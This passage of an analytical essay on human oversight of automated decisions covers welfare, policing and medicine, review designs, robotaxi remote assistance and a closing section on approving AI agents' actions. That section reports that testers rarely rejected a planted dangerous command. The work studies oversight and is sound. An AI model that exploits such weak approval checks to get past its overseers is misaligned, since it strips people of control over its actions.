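Several things besides automation bias could explain why officers let low ratings stand. Victims may have withheld facts out of fear or because they depended on the man for money, leaving the officer without evidence against the score. Police protection was also scarce. Eticas notes that the designers chose the thresholds partly to match the resources available, so an officer who raised a rating was asking for protection that the force might not be able to provide. The audit also cites an observation that officers relied on the computer more during the pandemic, when their workload rose, but it had no data on how this affected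 women's safety.

In January 2025 the Spanish government announced a major overhaul of VioGén after questions about its effectiveness, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025). The new version, VioGén 2, has no "no risk" category and requires officers to record more about each woman's circumstances. These changes give officers more information but no extra time or colleagues to send.

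### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefits, wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded ruinous repayments from them, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to choose which applications staff should check. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the model could give applicants without Dutch nationality a higher risk score, and staff checking those applications were not told why the score was high. They knew only that the model had rated the application as high risk, which can bias a review.

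But much of the harm came after a review had found a problem. The authority read the law as all or nothing, so if parents had received €10,000 in a year and could not account for €300 of their childcare costs, it could demand the whole €10,000 back. The country's highest administrative court upheld this reading until October 2019. An official who thought the demand was cruel could therefore still believe the law required it, and even a perfectly accurate model would have led to the same demand.

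Officials also had incentives not to question the decisions. A fraud scandal in 2013 had put the authority under political pressure, and Amnesty reports that its fraud work had to bring in enough money to cover its costs. In 2017 an in-house lawyer, Sandra Palmen, advised that the authority had acted wrongly towards one large group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not follow the advice. A parliamentary inquiry published its findings, *Unprecedented Injustice*, in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

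Many parents came under suspicion through mass investigations of childcare agencies rather than individual risk scores. Automation bias may have contributed to some decisions, but law, policy and management explain more of the affair.

### Experiments on officials

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested whether people defer to algorithms in public decisions. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 people) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made a staffing decision about teachers, with a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert to help them. In all three experiments, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

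The second experiment also tested selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Members of the public did this whether the advice came from an algorithm or a person, but civil servants did not. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits affair, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the affair had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not hold later or in other countries.

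These experiments didn't find that people defer more to machines than to human experts. But people may defer too much to both, so the experiments can't show that officials catch errors.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides evidence from real decisions. Staff on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that predicts risk from government records and shows a score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases get a "mandatory" flag, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close one without an investigation. A technical fault then made the tool show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what staff had done in 11,802 referrals.

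Staff often overrode mandatory flags, but they were only modestly better at rejecting wrong flags than flags in general. They declined to investigate 34 percent of all cases with a mandatory flag and 43 percent of those that should not have had one.

Staff did much better when the score was too low. Among cases that showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They were about as likely to investigate a case that deserved a mandatory flag whatever score the tool displayed. Social workers also offered services more often in the underestimated cases that staff investigated, which suggests that staff had recognised real need.

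This is the reverse of the mammography experiments, in which readers often overlooked cancers that the AI had not marked. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. Hotline staff heard the caller and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so new recruits might do worse. However, the wrong scores were often only slightly off, and a score counted as wrong if it differed from what the model should have shown, whether or not it was accurate about the child.

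Discrimination is harder for a reviewer to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make a series of hiring or lending decisions with AI advice. Some received advice from an AI designed to be fair and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55 percent of cases, whether or not it was biased. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

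The participants rejected nearly half of the advice, so they were not passive. But the bias may not show in any single case, as with the health software that ranked Black patients as healthier than they were. The participants worked in human resources and banking rather than government, but officials would have the same difficulty.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Governments still remove checks to save time. In autumn 2025 the British tax authority, HMRC, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested they had left the country. Many had come home by a route the records missed, such as flying out of Belfast and returning through Dublin. HMRC had dropped a comparison with payroll records, which would have shown that some parents were still working in Britain. This was ordinary data matching, but an AI that flags suspected emigrants would need the same check.

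Language models pose a different problem because they can change the evidence officials see before they make a decision. The British Home Office tested one that summarises asylum interviews and published the results in 2025. It saved caseworkers an average of 23 minutes per case. But 9 percent of the summaries were inaccurate or lacked references to the transcript, and the Home Office removed them from the trial. In ordinary use, caseworkers would have to spot such summaries themselves, and reading the full transcript to do so would use up much of the time saved. Even a summary with no false statements could weaken a claim if it left out a threat or an injury.

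ProPublica reported a cruder failure at the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers. In 2025 a member of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to pick out contracts that the department could cancel. The model read only the beginning of each contract. It valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. It is unclear how many cancellations resulted from the model's mistakes.

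In health coverage, the main concern is financial incentives. In January 2026 Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, began a trial in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether Medicare should pay for certain treatments. A qualified clinician must make any decision to refuse. But the companies earn a share of the money that Medicare saves, so a clinician who questions many refusals reduces their employer's income. Medicare also adjusts the payments based on quality, which may offset some of this pressure.

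US forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship after an analyst's chatbot misidentified its cargo as parts for nuclear weapons, according to a September 2026 CNN report cited in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). In *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (2026), Keating says this looks like textbook automation bias, but acknowledges that the report does not explain how the analyst used AI or how officials found the error.

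### Why appeals find errors, and why they are not enough

The person affected by a decision often knows facts that the reviewer does not. The woman in the Robodebt example knows which months she worked, and she has a strong reason to find the payslips. A tribunal also looks at her whole case and has to give reasons, while a clerk may see only a score. Appeals therefore add independent evidence, which a second look at the same data does not. In Michigan, tribunals upheld the fraud finding in only 8 percent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

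But appeals correct an error only if the person appeals and wins:

share of wrong decisions corrected = share of wronged people who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

If 10 percent of wronged people appeal and 80 percent of them win, appeals correct 8 percent of the errors.

Few people appeal. In 2023, private Medicare plans refused 3.2 million requests to approve care in advance, according to the health-policy organisation KFF, whose figures cover plans whether or not they used AI. Patients or doctors appealed 11.7 percent of the refusals, and the plans reversed 81.7 percent of those at least in part. The share of all refusals that were wrong was therefore just under 10 percent if every unappealed refusal was sound, but about 80 percent if unappealed refusals were wrong as often as appealed ones. The appeals alone can't show which is closer to the truth. For the same reason, the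 8 percent figure from Michigan is not a reliable estimate of the share of all MiDAS accusations that were justified.

Some people never get the chance to appeal. Michigan's state auditor found that in 2014 the unemployment agency had not given proper notice to people MiDAS accused, so they could not appeal in time. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that people in Poland could not appeal against a profile, although some took complaints to the administrative courts.

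Winning an appeal may also help only the person who brought it. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous cases in which Australian tribunal members ruled against income averaging, but Robodebt continued. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and the government did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling would have been public. The government could therefore lose a case and keep using the same method on everyone else. In the Netherlands, by contrast, the court that parents appealed to agreed with the tax authority's harsh reading of the law.

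Automation can weaken appeals too. In 2024 Nevada approved a system based on Google's AI that would read transcripts of unemployment appeal hearings and draft decisions for a human referee to review. If the referee comes to rely on the draft, the appeal could repeat the kind of error it is supposed to correct.

Appeals also miss errors that nobody has a reason or a chance to report. People rarely challenge a benefit they should not have received. A woman whose risk VioGén rates too low may not know she has a score, and may learn it was wrong only when the man attacks her again.

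## Which designs help people catch more errors?

Many people never appeal, so the first reviewer is often the only person who can stop a wrong automated decision. Designers can change what that reviewer sees, when they see it and how the rest of the job works. The most useful changes help the reviewer tell wrong outputs from right ones. Many others only raise or lower how often the reviewer agrees with the AI, whether or not it is right.

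### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Seeing the AI's answer can pull people's judgement towards it, so one remedy is to have them record their own judgement first. The intensive care doctors who stopped most of the unsafe doses did this, but that study had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements how likely a defendant was to be guilty. A fictitious AI was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. On the third case, 66 percent of the people who judged before seeing the AI's answer were right, compared with 37 percent of those who had already seen it. But when the first group then saw the wrong answer and could confirm or change their own judgment, only 43 percent were right. In the other group, 34 percent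 were right at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

Deciding first can also reduce the benefit of good advice. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's. On the findings that experts agree about most, they were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. When the AI was right, those who answered first were right 94 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the others. If these small differences are real, deciding first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than a third of the time. Deciding first took no longer on average, but the radiologists who did so found the AI useful for only 17 percent of images, compared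 with 36 percent for the others.

In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 US doctors worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 percent, and those who answered first scored 82 percent, a gap that could be due to chance. Both groups did better than doctors using conventional references, who scored 75 percent. The AI was instructed to analyse each case independently, but its answers seemed to draw on the doctor's when the prompt included them. Software can prevent this by generating the AI's answer before the AI receives the doctor's.

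These studies mostly used an AI whose quality stayed steady. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested what happens when the AI gets worse. They asked 48 physicians and final-year medical students to classify 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. The AI was right on 90 percent of the first ten sounds, then 60 percent, then 50 percent, and finally none.

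The participants' accuracy fell from 81 to 58 percent, and deciding before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. On the last ten sounds, those who decided first scored 52 percent and the others 65 percent. The unaided answers of those who decided first had not become less accurate, so they must have changed some right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the AI, and answering first protects people only if they trust their answer enough to keep it. Only 12.5 percent of all participants said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

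A reviewer can't be swayed by the AI's answer if they never see it. In the simulated procedure described earlier, a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person breaks any tie. Berger and colleagues found that this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, averaged over ten datasets. However, it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the dataset, and was about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. It improved accuracy by making better use of the AI's correct answers, so it is a poor choice where the main aim is to catch the AI's errors.

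### Making people stop and think

Deciding first is one kind of cognitive forcing, which interrupts a quick judgement so that the person has to think. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), the best-known experiment with AI, Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to either choose an ingredient before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

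When the AI was wrong, participants in the three forcing conditions followed it 48 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for those who saw its suggestion immediately. The forcing groups also chose the right ingredient more often, 27 percent of the time compared with 8 percent. But people with no AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time on the same meals, so forcing removed less than half of the harm from the wrong advice.

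Across all the meals, accuracy was 57 percent with forcing and 56 percent without. These averages imply that on the meals the AI got right, accuracy was about 67 percent with forcing and 72 percent without, so forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of the AI in general. That is still useful if following a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

Participants also found the forcing designs more complex. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that an interruption has to be annoying enough to make people think, but that too much interruption can overload them and make their work worse. Staff who face the same interruption hundreds of times a week may also learn to click through it, and a 15-minute online experiment can't show whether they would.

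A "not sure" button lets a reviewer pass a case to someone with more time, but people may stop using it once they have seen an AI's answer. In an experiment with 876 people, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that when little was at stake, showing AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by 33 percentage points and their accuracy by 20 points. Raising the stakes recovered about 7 points of accuracy. An office that wants staff to admit doubt should therefore probably ask whether they are sure before showing them the AI's answer.

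### Explanations

Explanations can make an AI's wrong answer more convincing, although they should also help people spot bad reasoning. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues (2020) asked people to judge whether reviews were positive or negative and to answer questions from a law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted phrases from the review.

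Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task. On beer reviews, people scored 89 percent with the confidence score alone and 88 percent when an explanation was added. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, these explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and law school questions, but not on book reviews, where people could easily see most of the AI's mistakes.

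Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that explanations help when they make checking easier. The effort of checking matters here, as it does in Moray's account of sensible checking, so an explanation that doesn't change that effort won't change how often people check.

In one study, people solved mazes with four possible exits, helped by an AI that chose the right exit 80 percent of the time. When the AI was wrong, its route passed through a wall. Highlighting the route on the maze made people less likely to accept wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve by hand, but not in smaller ones. Written directions ("left, up, right...") contained the same information but didn't help, because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze.

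In another version, the highlighting turned blue where the route crossed a wall, and none of the wrong answers misled the 15 people who saw it. That group is very small, and the result has limited practical use because software that can tell when a route crosses a wall could reject the route without a person's help. Explanations are most valuable when they direct a person to something that the person can check quickly and the software can't.

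Results since 2025 mostly support this view. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and specifications. Some participants could also see what the AI had concluded from each source separately. The researchers arranged the cases so that the AI was right 75 percent of the time whether or not its two conclusions agreed. People followed the AI more when they saw that the two agreed, even though it was no more likely to be right. Seeing a conflict didn't change their decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, apparently because people followed the AI more often and it was usually right.

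Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that influenced the AI, may have a similar effect. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* studied people reading X-rays with a heatmap and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, the fall was 9.6 points.

### Showing the evidence

Designers can also put the original evidence beside the AI's recommendation. This helps most when the reviewer can see evidence that the AI didn't select. For example, hotline staff in Allegheny County could look up records that the tool had misread.

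Evidence selected by an AI can mislead the people checking its answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin conditions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from medical sources. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could then change their own answer. Their average accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

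The passages were a useful guide on average. The model was right 93 percent of the time when most of the physicians rating a question thought at least one passage supported its answer, and 66 percent when they didn't. But sometimes a passage seemed to support a wrong answer. When the model was wrong and physicians had first answered correctly, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no support for the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they saw some.

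These numbers are small, and the comparison depends on the physicians' own ratings. A physician already inclined to accept the model's answer may have been more likely to see support for it. Every physician saw the passages, so the study can't show how they would have done with the answer alone. A cautious design would let the reviewer open the whole document and search for evidence against the answer, although that takes longer than reading a passage.

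### Confidence scores

Reviewers can use confidence scores to decide where to spend time, but only if the scores are calibrated, so that about 80 percent of the outputs marked 80 percent are right, for example. Engineers check calibration by comparing past scores with outcomes, and adjust the scores if they don't match.

Bansal and colleagues adjusted their scores in this way. On the beer reviews, people with the AI's answers and scores were right 89 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the AI and 82 percent for people alone. All the groups with AI saw its scores, so it isn't clear how much the scores contributed. The scores did separate likely errors from other answers well, since seven of the AI's eight errors were among the 25 reviews with lower scores. A reviewer who concentrated on those 25 would be checking answers that were wrong 28 percent of the time, compared with 16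 percent overall. The eighth error had a high score, which would have made it harder to catch.

A confidence score may also have little effect on people who already see an explanation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a warning when the AI was unsure made no significant difference.

Simple labels can make small differences in an AI's confidence look large. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, the AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 percent. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48 percent of the findings just above that threshold, but 20 percent of those just below it. A label such as "high risk" could have the same effect on a benefits officer.

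Calibration can also go out of date. Schlicker and colleagues told their participants that the AI was 96 percent accurate, a figure that came from earlier tests and soon stopped being true. The figure may have led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the AI. A hospital or agency that displays confidence scores has to keep checking them against results.

### Time, breaks and practice

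None of these designs will work if the reviewer has no time to use them. Time pressure made the pathologists rely more on the AI, but Rosbach and colleagues note that while some earlier studies also found more reliance on automation under time pressure, others found less. Some people may ignore the machine when they face a deadline because reading its advice takes time.

Regular breaks and rotation between tasks may do little to prevent the vigilance decrement in people who control their own pace. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* found that readers' performance mostly improved as a session went on. Unlike a radar echo, which disappears if the operator misses it, a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader wants. The paper also cites a study of 22 airport baggage screeners, who controlled their own timing and showed little evidence of decline.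 Rotation therefore makes most sense for people who watch a live process, such as control room operators.

Practice without the AI helps people keep the skills they need to check it. The best evidence comes from studies of pilots, and no one knows how much practice doctors and officials need. Having staff decide before they see the AI's answer gives them some practice on every case, which might justify the design even where it doesn't help them catch more errors.

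Training works better when people experience the machine's failures than when they only hear about them. In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's life-support experiment, people whose training included wrong diagnoses from the computer later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. An organisation that uses AI could build such training from its own records of past errors and update it whenever the supplier changes the model.

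### Freedom to disagree and knowledge of results

Gaube and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Small obstacles can weaken that power. The Polish clerks, for example, had to justify disagreeing with the computer but not agreeing with it. Requiring a short reason for either decision removes that difference, but adds time to every case. Managers shouldn't treat a high override rate as a sign of poor work, because the right rate depends on how often the machine is wrong.

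Feedback lets reviewers learn when to disagree with the AI, but they can draw the wrong lesson from a few results. Bansal and colleagues told participants after each answer whether they were right, and some changed their strategy. One stopped taking the AI's advice after getting two answers wrong, while another began to follow it every time. A monthly summary of which kinds of output were wrong would probably be more reliable than a reviewer's memory of a few striking cases.

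An agency also needs to follow up a sample of all decisions. If it investigates only the claims that officers uphold, the officers will never learn about the guilty people they cleared.

### False threats in airport baggage

Reviewers who rarely see an error can lose the habit of looking for one. Airport security officers have a similar problem because almost no passengers carry bombs or guns. Many airports use threat image projection, which adds false threats to the images officers see. It is the best-developed example of using planted cases to keep people alert, although it isn't a check on AI.

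The system has a library of X-ray images of weapons and explosives. During normal work, it merges one with the X-ray of a passenger's bag, adjusting the colours so that the object seems to be inside. After the officer decides whether the bag is safe, the system reveals that the threat was false. It also records the officer's hit rate, the share of false threats they detect. Under EU rules, officers who fall below a minimum hit rate must have extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

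False threats should improve detection by making threats seem more common. Officers will then search bags on weaker evidence, which signal detection theory calls a lower criterion, so they will also search more harmless bags. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2007 that people caught more rare targets after short periods in which targets were common and they received feedback.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether scattered test images have this benefit, whether the benefit extends to targets that look different from the test images, and whether it depends on feedback. The second question matters most for AI, because staff can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of.

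Officers may also learn to recognise the tests. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, asked 51 officers at a European airport to rate 600 test images. They judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. For example, a weapon might seem to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse where no attacker would hide it. The share was 8 percent for bags but 65 percent for loose items in trays.

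The average hit rate at this airport was 88 percent. If officers had detected every unrealistic threat, they could have reached that average by finding only about 82 percent of the realistic ones. The true gap may be smaller, because the researchers had shown the officers what flaws to look for, and the officers thought only 14 percent of the images looked artificial overall. The greater danger is that officers start checking whether an image is a test rather than looking for a bomb.

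An office that uses AI could plant wrong recommendations in the same way. It would need to vary them, base them on real errors and make sure none affects a real person. A later section covers how planted errors can also measure how well reviewers perform.

### A design for reviewing fraud flags

Suppose an AI flags 1,000 benefit claims a month as possible fraud, 300 of them wrongly, and an officer decides whether to clear each claim or accuse the claimant. Here a catch means clearing one of the 300 wrongly flagged claims, and a false override means clearing one of the 700 fraudulent ones.

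Every number in the table is assumed. The experiments suggest the direction of most of the effects but not their size in a benefits office. Each row adds one change to the design in the row above.

| Design | Catch rate | False-override rate | Innocent people accused | Real cases cleared | Minutes per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk label only, with a written reason needed to clear a claim | 40% | 5% | 180 | 35 | 6 |
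| Short reason needed for either decision | 50% | 8% | 150 | 56 | 8 |
| Original records on screen, with the conflicting entries marked | 65% | 6% | 105 | 42 | 9 |
| Officer decides before seeing the risk score | 68% | 7% | 96 | 49 | 10 |
| Phone call to the claimant or employer in half the cases | 85% | 4% | 45 | 28 | 20 |
| 20 planted flags a month, with feedback | 88% | 5% | 36 | 35 | 20.4 |

Asking officers for a reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI makes it easier to disagree, so they catch more of its errors but also clear more real cases. Marking the conflicting records helps them tell the errors from the real cases. For example, the screen might show that the AI counted a payslip from June against a benefit paid in September, which an officer can check in seconds. This change spares 45 more innocent people for about 17 extra hours of work a month.

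Deciding first also takes about 17 hours but spares only nine more people. Given the results with heart sounds, it could have no effect or even do harm, so the office should try it with some of its officers before requiring it of everyone. After the officer decides, the screen could show a calibrated figure, such as "70 of the last 100 flags like this were correct", instead of the "high risk" label. The table includes no effect from this change because the experiments haven't isolated one.

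The phone calls help most because they bring in facts that neither the AI nor the file contains. They also take the most time, with 500 calls of 20 minutes each adding 167 hours a month. The planted flags take only about 7 hours a month, but they make officers slightly more suspicious of every flag, so officers dismiss a few more real cases. The software must stop any planted flag from producing a letter or changing a payment.

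The full design takes 340 hours a month, compared with 100 for the first. If managers still expect officers to finish a case in six minutes, the officers will probably skip the calls, and the office will lose most of the benefit. Even if officers have enough time, they won't catch fraud that the AI never flags, because those claims don't reach them.

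## When should the person be given a different job, or none?

In the most thorough design for reviewing fraud flags, officers spend most of their 340 hours on claims that the AI flagged correctly. An agency could use some of that time differently, or leave the whole decision to a person or to the AI. The table lists the main alternatives to having a person review every output.

| Arrangement | Where it fits | How it fails |
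|---|---|---|
| The machine decides clear cases and passes on uncertain ones | Many cases, with confidence scores that match results | Wrong answers with high scores never reach a person |
| A person audits a sample of decisions | Errors that follow a pattern and that staff can reverse | Most individual errors stand, and the sample misses rare ones |
| Independent limits block dangerous actions | Dangers that engineers can define in advance | The limits miss unforeseen dangers and may block a necessary action |
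| The task stays manual | Few cases, grave errors and no practical way to check a machine | Human error and delay |
| The machine acts alone | Decisions too fast for people, or on which the machine is clearly better | Nobody may be ready to take over |

### Passing on uncertain cases

Usually, the machine decides a case if its confidence is above a threshold and passes it to a person if not. Let *q* be the chance that the machine is right, *h* the chance that a person deciding alone would be wrong, and *k* the cost of the person's time as a fraction of the harm from a wrong decision. Passing the case to a person is worthwhile when 1 − *q* is greater than *h* + *k*, so the threshold is 1 − *h* − *k*. If people get 5 percent of cases wrong and *k* is 1 percent, the threshold is 94 percent.

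Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 claims, and the software's confidence scores are accurate.

| Machine's confidence | Claims | Wrong if the machine decides | Wrong if a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 8,000 | 80 | 400 |
| 90% | 1,500 | 150 | 75 |
| 60% | 500 | 200 | 25 |

The machine alone would make 430 errors, and people alone would make 500. With a threshold of 94 percent, people decide only the 2,000 less certain claims, and the total falls to 180 errors. This assumes people do as well on those claims as on the rest. If they got 12 percent of those claims wrong, they would do worse than the machine on the middle group, and the office should send people only the 500 least certain claims.

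The rule fails when the software reports high confidence in wrong answers. Suppose employers adopt a new payslip format, and the software misreads 300 claims it would otherwise have got right but still reports 99 percent confidence. Errors rise from 180 to 480. Staff receive the same 2,000 claims as before, so they have no sign of a problem. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the misread claims have the same score as thousands of claims the software read correctly.

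A random audit could reveal the problem. If staff checked 200 of the 8,000 high-confidence claims, they would expect to find about two errors before the new format was introduced and nine or ten afterwards. That increase should prompt an investigation, although the audit would correct only a few of the errors. Random audits are unlikely to catch rare, catastrophic errors. If one decision in 10,000 is catastrophic, a sample of 200 has only a 2 percent chance of including one.

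The Swedish MASAI trial used a more cautious kind of sorting, in which a radiologist still read every scan.

### Limits that don't depend on anyone noticing

An interlock prevents an action unless a set condition holds. For example, it can stop a train from moving while its doors are open. A drug pump with a fixed maximum dose could block an extreme overdose, like some of those in the intensive care experiment, even if the doctor missed it. It would not stop a dose within the limit but wrong for the patient.

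The limit should have its own sensor and software, because otherwise one fault could cause the machine to make an error and disable the protection too. Engineers also have to decide what happens when the limit is wrong, since an unusual emergency may require an action that is normally dangerous.

Where engineers can't define such limits and people can't check the output in time, keeping the task manual may be safest. The December 2025 guidance on operational technology takes roughly this position on using language models for safety decisions.

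### How driverless cars ask for help

Waymo runs taxis with nobody behind the wheel, so it doesn't rely on a driver to stay alert for rare failures. When the software is uncertain, it sends a specific question to a remote assistance worker. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control*, the software can reject the worker's advice, and the workers don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 workers were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43.

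Other companies have similar arrangements, though Tesla's staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office. The cars are often designed to reach a "minimal risk condition" if they lose contact with staff, usually by pulling over. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often staff intervene, so outsiders can't tell how much the cars depend on staff.

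The person who answers can also be wrong. In January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped near a school bus and asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB found that a worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out, though there was no crash. The software had correctly referred the case to a person, but the person's answer turned a safe stop into an illegal manoeuvre. The companies had told Senator Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice.

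### The San Francisco power cut

A confidence threshold treats each case separately, but one event can push a whole fleet below it at once. On 20 December 2025 a substation fire cut power to about 30 percent of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes send staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

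An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each need help once every two hours, and ten workers each answer one request a minute. The workers can answer 600 requests an hour and receive about 400. Then a power cut makes each car need help after every ten minutes of driving. The workers can still answer only 600 requests an hour, so each car gets an answer once every 80 minutes and spends about 70 of those minutes waiting.

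The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That may be a count of stoppages rather than cars, because TechSpot's *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* puts Waymo's whole Bay Area fleet at more than 800. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

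Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, called this an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). More staff would have helped, but might not have been enough. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff may have needed to move them in a particular order instead of answering each car's request separately.

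Waymo has since given its cars more information about power cuts so that they cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should reduce requests, but it also removes a human check, so it improves safety only if the software is usually right.

New problems keep appearing as Waymo's robotaxi service grows. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes a recall after Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Waymo paused its service there in November because several cars got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. When a car gets stuck, the company can at least tell that something is wrong. Driving into a closed road is more like a confident error, and other cars in the fleet can repeat it because they run the same software.

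### How safe the service is

By June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo calculates that they had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 percent fewer than the 58 expected of average drivers over the same distance in the same areas. They also had 82 percent fewer crashes involving any injury. These are the company's own figures, but it publishes the underlying data and has described its methods in peer-reviewed papers.

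The reductions are too large for small flaws in the comparison to explain, but the comparison covers only surface streets, not freeways, in cities with little snow. Quartz adds that the cars use only roads mapped in advance. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the data don't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The distance driven is also still too short to show whether Waymo prevents deaths. At the national rate of about 12 deaths per billion miles, only about three would be expected.

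Crash figures also leave out the harm done when a car blocks an ambulance. They come from cars with remote staff available, so they are evidence about the software with that support, not the software alone.

### Approving what AI agents do

An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as editing files or running commands. Many agents pause for approval before risky steps. The evidence on how people respond to these requests comes mostly from programmers, but staff at a hospital or utility would face the same repeated requests if its agents could change records or settings.

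Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

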